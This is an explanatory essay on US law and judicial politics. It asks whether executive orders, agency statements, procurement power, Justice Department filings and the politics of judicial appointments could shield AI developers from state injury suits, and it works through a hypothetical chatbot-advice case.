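Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The conditions must be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money, and the pressure must not amount to compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Court found that threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which for many was more than a tenth of their budget, did amount to compulsion.

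A president has less freedom than Congress to set conditions on federal grants, because Congress controls spending. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, since Congress had not authorised the condition. Most appeals courts that considered similar conditions on police grants also rejected them, though the court covering New York upheld them in 2020. On AI, much would depend on how much discretion Congress gave the Commerce Department in the 2021 broadband law. Congress passed that law mainly to connect homes to the internet, which has little to do with a state's rules on AI models.

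Even a lawful threat would work poorly against injury law. A governor can promise not to enforce a statute, but cannot promise that nobody will sue a pharmacy chain. To satisfy the federal government, a state legislature would have to pass a law limiting its own residents' claims.

### Regulations and policy statements

A regulation, unlike an executive order, can preempt state law, but only if the agency stays within the power Congress gave it. Some courts have let federal approvals of medical devices, drugs or pesticide labels block injury claims, but Congress had put an agency in charge of those products. No agency has comparable authority over chatbots in general.

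The disclosure standard that Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider would be hard to defend on that basis. Congress gave the commission power over communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and a language model is not obviously either. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the commission's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules because the commission had given up the authority over broadband that it needed to impose the ban. The commission would struggle to show that it has more authority over AI models. And a rule about what developers must disclose would not necessarily address whether a product was safe.

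The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, went further on July 1, 2026. It proposed a policy statement saying that AI companies may be breaking that ban if they train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses, according to Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. Companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states would risk federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Colorado had repealed the law the commission had in mind that May, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

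A policy statement cannot preempt state law by itself, so the Federal Trade Commission would need to persuade a court that a company could not obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception. That would be hard if the company could tell users how it had adjusted the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

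None of this would help the developer much in Hadley's case, because Hadley wants a chatbot that checks for kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen, and nobody would call that deceptive.

### Buying power and the Anthropic dispute

Federal procurement can block an injury claim without a new law from Congress when the government specifies a product's design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer after his son drowned, arguing that the escape hatch's design had trapped him. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for design defects when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If the Pentagon specified the design of an AI targeting system in detail,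 a soldier injured by it might have no claim against the developer. The defence would not cover a general-purpose model that the developer designed for everyone and also sold to the government, or a pharmacy chain's AI assistant.

The government can also use its buying power to punish a developer, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far courts will let it go. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the administration declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal provisions.

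The federal judge in San Francisco who granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the spring ruled on August 27 that the supply chain risk designation before her was unlawful. She found that it was "unlawful retaliation" against a company whose products posed no meaningful security threat (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing national-security work that the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was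 considering whether to seek further review.

A trial judge ruled for a developer against the executive, and an appeals court then let the executive have much of what it wanted by another legal route. The San Francisco ruling is decent evidence that a judge will rule against the White House on an AI matter it cares about a great deal. It is weaker evidence about injury suits, because the Pentagon was a party defending its own decision in that case, whereas in a case like Hadley's the government would only be expressing a preference about a dispute between other people.

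### What has moved so far

By early December 2026, the legal status of two state AI laws had changed during the federal campaign. A court temporarily changed the status of Minnesota's law without giving reasons. Colorado's legislature changed its own law, and it is difficult to say how much of that change the federal government caused.

The evidence that federal pressure changed Colorado's law is mostly timing. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, then replaced the law within weeks of the federal government's intervention. But Colorado had been trying to change the law since before then. Polis invited revisions when he signed it in 2024, a special session delayed it in August 2025, and a working group he convened that autumn produced the recommendations behind the replacement. He had also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. His draft came out in March, before xAI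 sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The June deadline probably also pushed legislators to act. Colorado would probably have narrowed the law anyway, though the lawsuit added urgency and perhaps led to deeper cuts.

The new rules dividing fault between developers and deployers are the change that most directly affects who pays. They follow the approach in Polis's March draft, and the Justice Department had not asked for them in its complaint. These tools have not changed state negligence and product liability law, which Hadley and most other injured people would rely on.

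## How much weight do courts give the government's stated view?

The White House has stated its views on AI in orders and recommendations that do not bind judges, and the Justice Department has begun to repeat those views in court filings. Judges may still give them some weight, a practice known as deference. The weight depends on which part of the government holds the view and what the view concerns. Formally, the government's view gets no weight on most of the questions that decide who pays for an AI injury.

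### From Skidmore to Loper Bright

The modest form of deference comes from a suit between private parties. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for the nights they spent on the premises in case of fire. The federal official who administered the wage law had published guidance on waiting time and filed a brief. The Supreme Court said that judges did not have to follow his view but could look to it for guidance. The weight of his view would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how sound his reasoning was, whether his position had stayed consistent, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade".

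*Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) went much further. The Environmental Protection Agency had decided that a whole industrial plant could count as one source of air pollution, and the Clean Air Act did not settle whether it could. The Court told judges to enforce Congress's answer if Congress had addressed the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen. The Court reasoned partly that agencies answer to an elected president and judges do not, so an agency could rely on the current administration's idea of good policy. A change of president could therefore change how courts read an ambiguous statute.

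The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) traces the reasoning to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act and how courts review them. The Act tells judges to decide all relevant questions of law, and the majority held that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it. But if the best reading of a statute leaves a choice to the agency, the court checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and chose reasonably. Judges can also still consult an agency's view for whatever persuasive force it has under *Skidmore*.

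No federal agency administers the law of negligence, so neither doctrine ever gave the executive branch a say in how careful an Oregon pharmacy chain must be. In a suit like Paul Hadley's, over a chatbot's advice to a kidney patient, deference could matter through preemption, if an agency said that its statute displaced Oregon's rules. That was a promising route until the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* in 2024. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017) found that the federal appeals courts applied *Chevron* to about three-quarters of agencies' readings on preemption, and that the agencies won 79 percent of those cases, though the number of cases was small. The 2024 ruling took away a tool the Trump administration could have used against state AI laws.

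### Does deference change who wins?

Researchers have mostly tested the doctrines by counting how often agencies win under each. Eskridge and Baer (2008) did this for Supreme Court decisions from 1984 to 2006 that involved an agency's reading of a statute. Barnett and Walker did much the same for the appeals courts, using 1,558 agency readings from published decisions between 2003 and 2013 that mentioned *Chevron*.

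| Standard the court applied | Agency wins, Supreme Court | Agency wins, appeals courts |
|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| *Skidmore* | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| No deference | 66.0% | 38.5% |

*Chevron* seems to have mattered a great deal in the appeals courts and rather little in the Supreme Court, which applied it in only about a quarter of the cases where Eskridge and Baer thought it should have. But judges in both sets of cases chose which standard to apply. Judges who already thought the agency was right may have been readier to apply *Chevron*, which would widen the gap between the rows even if the doctrine changed no one's decision.

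Barnett and Walker also found that, across all standards, courts upheld 82 percent of agencies' long-standing readings but only 60 percent of those that contradicted an earlier one. Agencies did worst when they had changed position because of a new administration or for no clear reason. This suggests that the Trump administration's AI positions, which are new, may fare poorly in court. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on chatbots and bias, for example, has no record of consistent practice, so a judge applying *Skidmore* would have to find its reasoning persuasive by itself.

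Judges' own politics also affect how they treat agencies. Miles and Sunstein (2006) studied appeals court rulings on the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board and concluded that judges' political leanings influenced their votes, but less so when they sat with colleagues who leaned the other way. Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018), in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, revisited the question with a larger set of 1,613 readings from every kind of agency and found no sign that mixed panels behaved differently. The most liberal panels accepted conservative agency readings 18 percent of the time when they did not apply *Chevron* and 51 percent when they did. For the most conservative panels facing liberal readings, the figures were 18 and 66 percent. If *Chevron* did restrain judges this much, its end will leave more room for their politics. Part of the difference,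 though, could again come from judges choosing to apply *Chevron* when they were already inclined to agree with the agency.

A study covering a much longer period casts doubt on whether the deference doctrine matters at all. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used language models trained on experts' labels to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published decisions by the Supreme Court and the appeals courts since 1875. Agencies did not start winning more often after *Chevron*, nor did they gain consistently when courts became more deferential after 1937. Stiglitz acknowledges that these results could hide a real effect if agencies adopted bolder readings once they expected deference, so that extra losses cancelled out extra wins. He thinks judges lack the time to rethink most cases, so they tend to accept the agency's view whatever the doctrine. In the few cases they care about, he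 argues, any doctrine is flexible enough to let them reach the result they want. Judges are very likely to care about a major AI case.

Evidence since *Loper Bright* is still thin. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, found that agencies' readings prevailed in 52 of 91 decisions (57 percent) from the first 14 months, compared with more than 70 percent in studies of the *Chevron* years. Craig found that in the first six months courts upheld the government in 62.8 percent of cases outside criminal law and prisoners' petitions. Yet *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies*, which covered 173 decisions from before and after the ruling, reported that agencies' win rate rose by 8.5 percent. These studies sample different cases, so they can't settle whether agencies now lose more often, but agencies still win more often than not.

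The type of agency action may matter more than the average outcome. Craig found that courts struck down new regulations, in whole or part, almost 84 percent of the time. That figure comes from only about twenty rulings, and she thinks many of those regulations would have been vulnerable under *Chevron* too. Still, any federal rule written to displace state AI laws, such as the disclosure standard Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider, would be a new regulation, the type of action that has fared worst in court.

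*Skidmore* has so far done little to fill the gap. In 49 of Goodwin and Holm's cases, judges had to find the best reading of an unclear statute themselves. Agencies won eight of the 15 cases that discussed at least one *Skidmore* factor (53 percent) and 19 of the other 34 (56 percent). Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, argue that *Skidmore* now has a central role. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that welcomed the end of *Chevron*, predicts that it will fade in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply to Goodwin and Holm. Appeals courts have begun to differ on *Skidmore*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025).

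### How the government speaks in other people's lawsuits

All of these studies concern agencies interpreting the statutes they administer. When an injured person sues an AI developer, the executive branch will more often give its view through the Justice Department, without being a party to the case.

In the Supreme Court, the government states its view through the Solicitor General, who can file an amicus brief without anyone's permission. The justices sometimes ask for the Solicitor General's opinion before deciding whether to take a case. *The Loudest Voice at the Supreme Court* (Covert and Wang, 2021) found that when the justices let an outsider take part in oral argument, it is now almost always the Solicitor General. The side the office supports usually wins. From 1980 to about 2010, it won between 53 and 85 percent of the time, depending on the period, according to *The Supreme Court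 Compendium* (2012). But the office does lose, even on questions close to AI. In *Google v. Oracle*, a dispute over copying software code, the first Trump administration backed Oracle, but in 2021 the Court ruled six to two that Google's copying was fair use.

In trial courts, the government usually gives its view in a statement of interest. Under 28 U.S.C. § 517, the Attorney General can send any Justice Department lawyer to "attend to the interests of the United States" in any state or federal court, but the statute does not define those interests. The lawyers do not need the judge's permission to file a statement or, at trial level, the Solicitor General's approval (Zapana 2017, *The Statement of Interest as a Tool in Federal Civil Rights Enforcement*). They have filed some statements within days of a complaint and others years later. Judges can refuse to consider a statement, usually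 because it was filed too late.

Zapana found 614 cases since 1925 in which the government filed a statement without joining the suit. Only 17 were in state courts, where most injury suits begin, though state records are harder to search. About four-fifths of the 614 concerned traditional federal interests, such as government property, contracts or foreign policy. The rest dealt with newer subjects, such as policing and privacy, and their share grew quickly, from 7 of 159 cases before 2006 to 83 of 213 after 2011. A statement backing a developer in an injury suit would extend this trend but have few precedents.

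Courts give the executive's view great weight on the meaning of a treaty or on diplomatic immunity, but they owe it none on the meaning of an ordinary statute. In *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004), a woman sued Austria to recover Gustav Klimt paintings that the Nazis had taken from her family, and the government argued that the statute on suing foreign states did not apply to events that old. The Supreme Court disagreed and said the government's reading merited no special deference, though an opinion about the foreign-policy consequences of suing a particular country for particular conduct might well deserve some. The Trump administration's argument that lawsuits would weaken American AI companies against foreign rivals is much more general than that. The Justice Department also cannot easily rely on *Skidmore*, because the federal appeals court for the western states held in 2008 that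 a position taken only for litigation, with no official agency interpretation behind it, does not qualify.

Bartholomew (2024), in *The Dark Side of Antitrust Statements of Interest*, examined about 40 antitrust cases in which the department filed statements from 2009 on. The outcome matched the department's position in 46 percent of them, went against it in 15 percent, and did neither in the remaining 39 percent. Among the cases where the court took a side, the outcome matched the department's position 76 percent of the time. These figures count a match even when the judge ruled for different reasons, and judges often did not mention the statement.

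In 2019 MLex's *DOJ weighs in on more antitrust cases, with mixed success* reported that courts had adopted the Justice Department's view in eight cases and rejected it in five, while six ended without a decision on the point. The department's own count, from about the same time, was more favorable, with seven wins, no losses, and five cases in which it avoided a bad outcome.

### Why a win rate overstates persuasion

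Even an accurate count of how often courts side with the government would not show how many judges it persuaded, because the government chooses which cases to file in. Its lawyers have reason to prefer cases their side will probably win anyway, since a loss can set a bad precedent.

Comparing win rates can overstate how much weight courts give a government brief, because the government may file mostly in suits its side was already likely to win. In an invented example, the Justice Department files briefs for AI developers in 100 injury suits, and the developers win 75 percent of them. In 400 other suits it files nothing, and developers win 60 percent. The briefs may not account for the whole 15-point gap, because the department filed mostly in suits where earlier rulings already favoured the developer.

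| State of the law before the suit | Developer wins with a brief | Developer wins without a brief |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rulings favour the developer | 64 of 80 (80%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Question still open | 11 of 20 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| All suits | 75 of 100 (75%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The fair comparison is with similar suits that had no brief. If the 100 suits had gone the same way, developers would have won 75 percent of the 80 favourable ones, which is 60, and 45 percent of the 20 open ones, which is 9, for a total of 69. That leaves about six wins in a hundred to credit to the briefs, compared with 15 from the raw figures and 25 from a comparison with a coin toss. With only 100 briefs, a difference of six could easily be luck. Bartholomew had fewer than half as many cases and no comparison group.

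The researcher can only match cases on what the files record. If the department's lawyers also avoided developers with damaging internal emails, even the six wins could reflect which cases they chose rather than the department's influence. The department may also step in because its side is losing, in which case a raw win rate understates its influence. And the government doesn't pick every case, since the Supreme Court sometimes asks for the Solicitor General's view.

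Black and Owens applied this kind of matching to the Solicitor General, first to how the justices choose their cases in *Solicitor General Influence and Agenda Setting on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2011), then to the rest of the Court's work in their book *The Solicitor General and the United States Supreme Court* (2012). By comparing cases that were alike in other measurable ways, they concluded that the office influences which cases the justices take, who wins, what the opinions say and how the Court treats its precedents. This is the best evidence that a government brief can change results as well as predict them.

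Some of that influence probably comes from skill, however. *State Solicitors General, Appellate Expertise, and State Success* (Owens and Wohlfarth, 2014) used matching to compare states' lawyers and found that those from a specialist solicitor general's office were significantly more likely to win in the Supreme Court than the others. A state's lawyers do not speak for the president, so their advantage must come from something else, most likely experience. The Solicitor General also appears regularly before the same nine justices and has a reputation with them to protect, whereas a trial judge in Oregon may never have met the Justice Department lawyer who signs a statement of interest.

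### What an argument about innovation or national security can do

An AI developer with the government's support may tell the judge that liability would slow innovation or endanger national security. Neither argument is a defence to negligence, but some legal tests let judges consider them.

The clearest opening for the government's view comes when a judge decides whether to grant an injunction, or to suspend one during an appeal, because the judge must consider the public interest. In 2019 a federal trial judge ruled for the Federal Trade Commission against the chip maker Qualcomm and ordered it to change how it licensed its patents. The Justice Department disagreed with the commission and filed a statement of interest asking for a further hearing on the remedy, which the judge refused. On appeal the department supported Qualcomm again, and the Defense and Energy Departments warned that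 the order threatened national security. The appeals court suspended much of the order, observing that the government was divided over the public interest, and in 2020 it reversed the ruling. The Justice Department's position won, but the 2020 decision rested on antitrust law, and the judges might have reached it without the department's support.

Hadley wants money for an injury that has already happened, so his judge would not weigh the public interest in this way, but innovation could still come up. In many states, a jury deciding whether a design was defective compares the product's risks with its usefulness and asks whether a safer design was practical. Some state courts also consider the wider consequences for an industry and the public when they decide whether a company owed a duty of care. A government brief might help a developer on either point if it contained evidence, such as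 what it costs to make a chatbot check a patient's history. Simply asserting that America must lead in AI would not help a jury decide whether this chatbot should have recommended ibuprofen.

A brief can also influence a judge when no legal test gives it weight. Judges who handle every kind of case may welcome help with a technical one. Bartholomew quotes a federal judge in California who said she would feel differently about a filing from a government antitrust agency than about one from a private organisation. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, broadly supports the Justice Department's September 2026 filing in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. He would be surprised if a court cited the department's national security and competition arguments as its reason for reading the statute one way, but not if judges took account of them "below the surface".

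That kind of influence would be very hard to detect. A judge who rules for a developer after reading the government's brief can usually cite ordinary precedents that the developer's lawyers had already supplied, and sometimes a court gives no reasons at all, as in xAI's Minnesota appeal.

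## Do judges rule for the coalition that appointed them?

A judge may rule the way the White House wants even if the government's briefs have no effect, because presidents often choose judges who already share their views. The theory of regime politics goes further and holds that courts mostly serve the governing coalition that appointed their judges. If that were true for AI, developers could expect to win many cases without help from the Justice Department. There is good evidence that the appointing president's party affects how federal judges rule on average. The evidence that courts as a whole work for the governing coalition is much weaker, and very little of the evidence for either claim comes from injury suits.

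### How long the Supreme Court holds out

In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl questioned the common view that the Supreme Court protects minorities from majorities. For most of the Court's history, no polls could show what most Americans wanted, so he treated a law as the majority's wish if the House, the Senate and the president had approved it. By his count, the Court had struck down 86 provisions of federal law in 78 cases over 167 years. About half of those rulings came more than four years after the law passed, when the politicians behind it might already have lost power.

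In the other 38 cases, the law's supporters were probably still in office. Dahl judged that 23 of these concerned major policies, and in 17 of those Congress and the president later got the result they had wanted. The longest fight was over child labour. Congress restricted it in 1916, the Court struck down that law in 1918 and its replacement in 1922, and the justices accepted a new ban only in 1941.

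Dahl attributed this to appointments. A new justice arrived every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two in a four-year term, and presidents rarely choose people who oppose their main policies. Franklin Roosevelt waited four years for his first vacancy, and in the meantime the Court struck down much of his early economic programme. Dahl concluded that the Court almost always belongs to the dominant coalition, except while one coalition is replacing another. He thought it was most likely to succeed in resisting a majority that was weak or divided.

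Dahl's count covers only federal laws. Casper (1976), in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making*, replied that leaving out state laws had made the Court look far more passive than it was. Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, reports that the Court had struck down state and local policies in well over 1,100 cases and federal ones in just over 150. The state AI laws that Trump opposes are the kind of law Dahl left out, although Dahl did think the Court was most effective when it set limits for officials and state governments.

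### When politicians would rather a court decided

Graber (1993), in *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty*, looked at issues that split the governing coalition. Party leaders have good reasons to leave such an issue to judges. Doing so keeps their supporters together, shifts the blame to the judges, and may deliver a policy the leaders like but could not safely vote for.

Graber's main example is slavery in the western territories, which divided the Democrats in the 1850s. Congress twice passed laws that made it easy to appeal the question to the Supreme Court, and one senator remarked that it had enacted "not a law but a lawsuit". In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, which worsened the conflict. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 is a less disastrous example. Legislators could not agree on how strictly to regulate monopolies,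 so they wrote a vague law and left the justices to work out what it meant. Graber expects rulings on questions like these to match the views of the coalition's elite or its presidential wing.

The White House's request that Congress leave the copyright question to the courts is close to a modern example. Republicans disagree about AI training, and if judges decide the question, Republicans in Congress avoid a vote that would set technology companies against musicians and publishers.

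Politicians can also use courts to protect a policy from later elections. Gillman (2002), in *How Political Parties Can Use the Courts to Advance Their Agendas*, studied 1875 to 1891, when Republicans wanted to protect national businesses from hostile state governments. Congress let companies move more lawsuits from state courts to federal ones, which Republican presidents filled with judges who favoured a national market. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Judiciary During the Gilded Age* notes that Congress had begun opening federal courts to more kinds of cases soon after the Civil War, partly to help freed people avoid discrimination.

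A similar law today could send every suit against an AI developer to federal court. It would change which judges hear a case like Paul Hadley's without changing negligence law. The June House draft would have done the same for catastrophe suits against auditors.

Whittington argues that politicians in power put up with judges who strike down laws because friendly judges can remove obstacles that the politicians cannot remove themselves. In the early 1960s, rural legislators in many states refused to redraw electoral districts that gave their voters extra weight. The Kennedy administration urged the Supreme Court to let federal courts hear challenges to these districts, and the Court agreed in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). In 1894, President Grover Cleveland had to accept an income tax he disliked to get a tariff bill through Congress. The Court struck down the tax a year later, and Whittington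 doubts that Cleveland minded.

Trump's campaign against state AI laws follows the same logic. After Congress failed to pass a moratorium, the Justice Department went to court. But Whittington adds that friendly judges do not necessarily do what politicians want. When President George W. Bush signed a campaign finance law in 2002, he named the provisions he hoped the Court would strike down, but the justices upheld most of the law.

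### What happened when researchers tested the theory

Almost any ruling can look useful to someone in the governing coalition, so the theory needs tests it could fail. In *Party, Policy, or Duty*, Keck (2006) examined all 53 federal statutes the Supreme Court struck down in its 1981 to 2005 terms, and compared the legislators who passed each law with the justices who voted to strike it down. Republican justices striking down a Democratic law would suggest partisanship, and conservative justices striking down a liberal law would suggest policy preferences. But in the largest group of cases, liberal and conservative justices together struck down a law that both parties had supported. Keck thinks those justices may have been acting on their view of a judge's duty.

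Matthew Hall's 2012 test focused on the newer versions of the theory. Shortell (2017) explains in *Reinvigorating Regime Politics* that if those versions are right, the Court should strike down a law mainly when the justices agree with the politicians now in office and those politicians disagree with the ones who passed the law. Most of the rulings Hall studied did not meet these conditions, even after he relaxed his assumptions.

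Hall and Ryan Black then studied state laws and found that the Court was no more likely to strike one down when the state's government was ideologically further from the federal government. This result matters most for AI, because it undercuts the idea that the justices will strike down state AI laws simply because the national coalition dislikes them. Hall warned, however, that his ideology scores might be too crude to capture what the theory means by a coalition.

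A later paper, *Judicial Majoritarianism* (Hall and Ura 2015), gives Dahl more support. It tracked every important federal law enacted from 1949 to 2008, including those the Court never reviewed. The Court was less likely to strike down laws that had strong support among current lawmakers, mostly because the justices rarely agreed to hear challenges to them. Hall and Ura attribute this to caution towards Congress, since shared policy views between justices and lawmakers did not seem to explain the pattern. Dahl may therefore have been right that the Court seldom defies a current majority, but wrong that appointments are the reason.

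Nearly all this work is about the Supreme Court striking down laws. Shortell points out that such rulings are a small part of what judges do, and that researchers have largely ignored the lower courts. *Trial Courts, Local Regimes, and the Maintenance of Power* makes a similar criticism. Researchers have hardly tested regime politics on ordinary trials like Hadley's.

### Party and loyalty in the votes of individual judges

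Individual judges leave a much larger record. Federal appeals courts are especially useful to study because they assign judges to three-member panels more or less at random, so the mix of cases should be about the same across panels. If panels with more Republican appointees reach different results, the judges are the likely reason. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein and three co-authors found that appointees of the two parties voted differently in many areas of law. Judges also voted more predictably along party lines when they sat with colleagues appointed by the same party.

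Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, studied 32,771 panel decisions from 2017 to 2025, coding each outcome as liberal or conservative by the type of case and which side won. All-Democratic panels reached conservative outcomes 46 percent of the time and all-Republican panels about 68 percent, and each extra Republican appointee added roughly seven points. The gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels grew from about 5 points in 1970 to about 20 in 2025. This is strong evidence that the judges Hadley drew on appeal could matter, though an average across all case types may not hold for state injury law.

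Business regulation shows a similar gap. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026) covers appeals court reviews of National Labor Relations Board decisions since March 2021. The board won 81 percent of cases before panels with a majority of Democratic appointees and 70 percent before panels with a majority of Republican appointees.

Trump's appointees have not produced more conservative outcomes than other Republican appointees, including in the 9,883 cases the study classed as economic, according to Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler. But when they were the only Republican appointee on a panel, they were about 4.5 percentage points more likely to write a dissent than other Republican appointees in that position. A dissent does not change the outcome of the case, though it can give a later court an argument to adopt.

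Loyalty to a president is different from loyalty to a party. In a 2016 paper on Supreme Court votes from 1937 to 2014, Lee Epstein and Eric Posner found that justices voted for the government more often while the president who had appointed them was in office than under later presidents, even those of the same party. The effect was much stronger among Democratic appointees.

Klerman's *Are Trump Judges Different?* (2026) found signs of something similar in the lower courts. He counted votes in challenges to Trump's immigration policies from January to August 2025. Trump's lower-court appointees voted for the government 58 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for other Republican presidents' appointees and 21 percent for Democratic presidents' appointees. Almost all the difference came from younger judges. Trump appointees aged 55 or under sided with the government in 8 of 10 votes,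 and older ones in 3 of 9.

Klerman suspects that the younger judges hope for promotion. Nineteen votes is very little evidence, and other researchers found the age pattern in gun cases but not in religious freedom cases. If promotion is the motive, it should weaken from January, when a Democratic Senate can block Trump's nominees, and it would probably be weak anyway in an injury suit that Trump had not heard of.

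The Supreme Court's record with companies may matter more to developers than the justices' loyalty to any president. Epstein and Mitu Gulati reported in 2022 that businesses had won about 63 percent of their cases against non-business opponents under Chief Justice John Roberts, the highest rate under any chief justice in a century. The justices choose which cases to hear, so this does not mean a typical company has a 63 percent chance of winning. Still, a developer with a defence under federal law would want its case to reach these justices.

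### The second Trump administration in court

The many legal challenges to Trump's second-term agenda are a good test of how judges treat a president's own policies. The New York Times' *Trump's 'Superstar' Appellate Judges Have Voted 133 to 12 in His Favor* (2026) covers more than 500 orders from 2025. Progressive Review's *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026) relays the newspaper's results for each level of court. The watchdog group Court Accountability separately counted 245 trial court orders and found that Trump had won 41 percent, according to The Daily Beast's *New Study Shows Shocking Extent of Trump Appointees' Loyalty*. *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping The Federal Courts* (Rubino, 2026) gives the same trial court figure and adds figures for the higher courts.

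| Federal court | Rulings for Trump, New York Times | Rulings for Trump, Rubino |
|---|---|---|
| District (trial) courts | 25% | 41% |
| Courts of appeals | 51% | 45% |
| Supreme Court | 88% | 84% |

The two trial court figures differ widely, probably because the counts include different orders. In both counts, Trump did much better in the Supreme Court than anywhere else.

In the New York Times count of appeals court votes, Trump's appointees voted for his policies 92 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for other Republican presidents' appointees and 27 percent for Democratic presidents' appointees. These gaps are far wider than those Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler found across all published cases. The appointing president seems to matter most when his own agenda is at stake. Hadley's suit looks much more like an ordinary case, although a Justice Department filing for the developer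 might make it slightly less so.

Trial judges and Supreme Court justices hear different cases. People who challenge a policy choose where to sue and favour districts where the judges seem likely to agree with them. The administration then chooses which losses to appeal. According to The Contrarian's *Donald Trump Is Losing in Court*, an opinion piece that reworks the New York Times figures, the administration lost about 323 of 431 cases in the trial courts and appealed 156. Fewer than 5 percent of cases had reached the Supreme Court, according to Democracy Forward (2026), a group that litigates against the administration. The government's lawyers can pick their strongest cases for the justices, so an 88 percent win rate there does not mean that 88 percent of Trump's policies are lawful.

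Most of the justices' rulings also came on emergency applications, where the question is whether a policy may go ahead while the lawsuit continues. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* found that the administration won 21 of 27 such orders in the year to January 2026, or 78 percent. It left out requests on which the justices had put off a decision, including one over Trump's attempt to fire Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. That delay left in place a lower court's ruling against him. Counting that case and a similar one over a Federal Reserve governor as losses would lower the figure to 72 percent.

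Precedent also binds the two courts differently. When Trump fired members of independent commissions, a trial judge had to follow a 1935 Supreme Court decision that limited a president's power to fire such officials, but the justices could reconsider it. And Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices, while the trial courts are much more mixed.

Party explains less in the trial courts, where judges evidently still reject a weak case from a president who shares their politics. The political scientist Adam Bonica found that the administration had lost 72 percent of rulings by Republican appointees and 80 percent of those by Democratic appointees, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump's Stunning Streak of Losses in Lower Courts*. In Trump's first term, his administration similarly won only 36 percent of the time before Republican appointees in challenges to agency policies, according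 to a study described in ABA Journal's *Trump administration wins only 36% of time before GOP-appointed judges*. Four earlier presidents had won 68 to 84 percent of the time before politically aligned judges.

### Why AI liability fits the theory loosely

Regime politics depends on a coalition that agrees on what it wants, but both parties are divided internally over developers' liability. A judge who wanted to serve the Republican coalition in Hadley's case would first have to decide whether to follow Trump or senators such as Josh Hawley.

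Congress has also passed no statute on who pays for AI injuries, so judges have no enacted compromise to protect or undo. Once Democrats control Congress in January, there will be no lawmaking majority, as Dahl defined it, on the issue unless they strike a deal with Trump. Dahl thought courts had the most room to act on their own when the majority was weak.

Presidents don't choose state judges, and voters in most states elect at least some of them. A judge who faces voters has different reasons to be careful than one with a job for life. Alexander Tabarrok and Eric Helland found in 1999 that injury awards against out-of-state businesses were larger in states where judges run for election as party candidates. AI developers are out-of-state businesses almost everywhere, and so is the Texas pharmacy chain that Hadley is suing.

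Judicial elections can also help companies. Michael Kang and Joanna Shepherd found in 2011 that state supreme court justices who received more campaign money from business groups voted in favor of businesses more often. The link was statistically significant only for justices elected with party labels. Oregon's judicial elections are nonpartisan, so neither finding clearly applies there, and neither is evidence that the White House can influence an Oregon judge.

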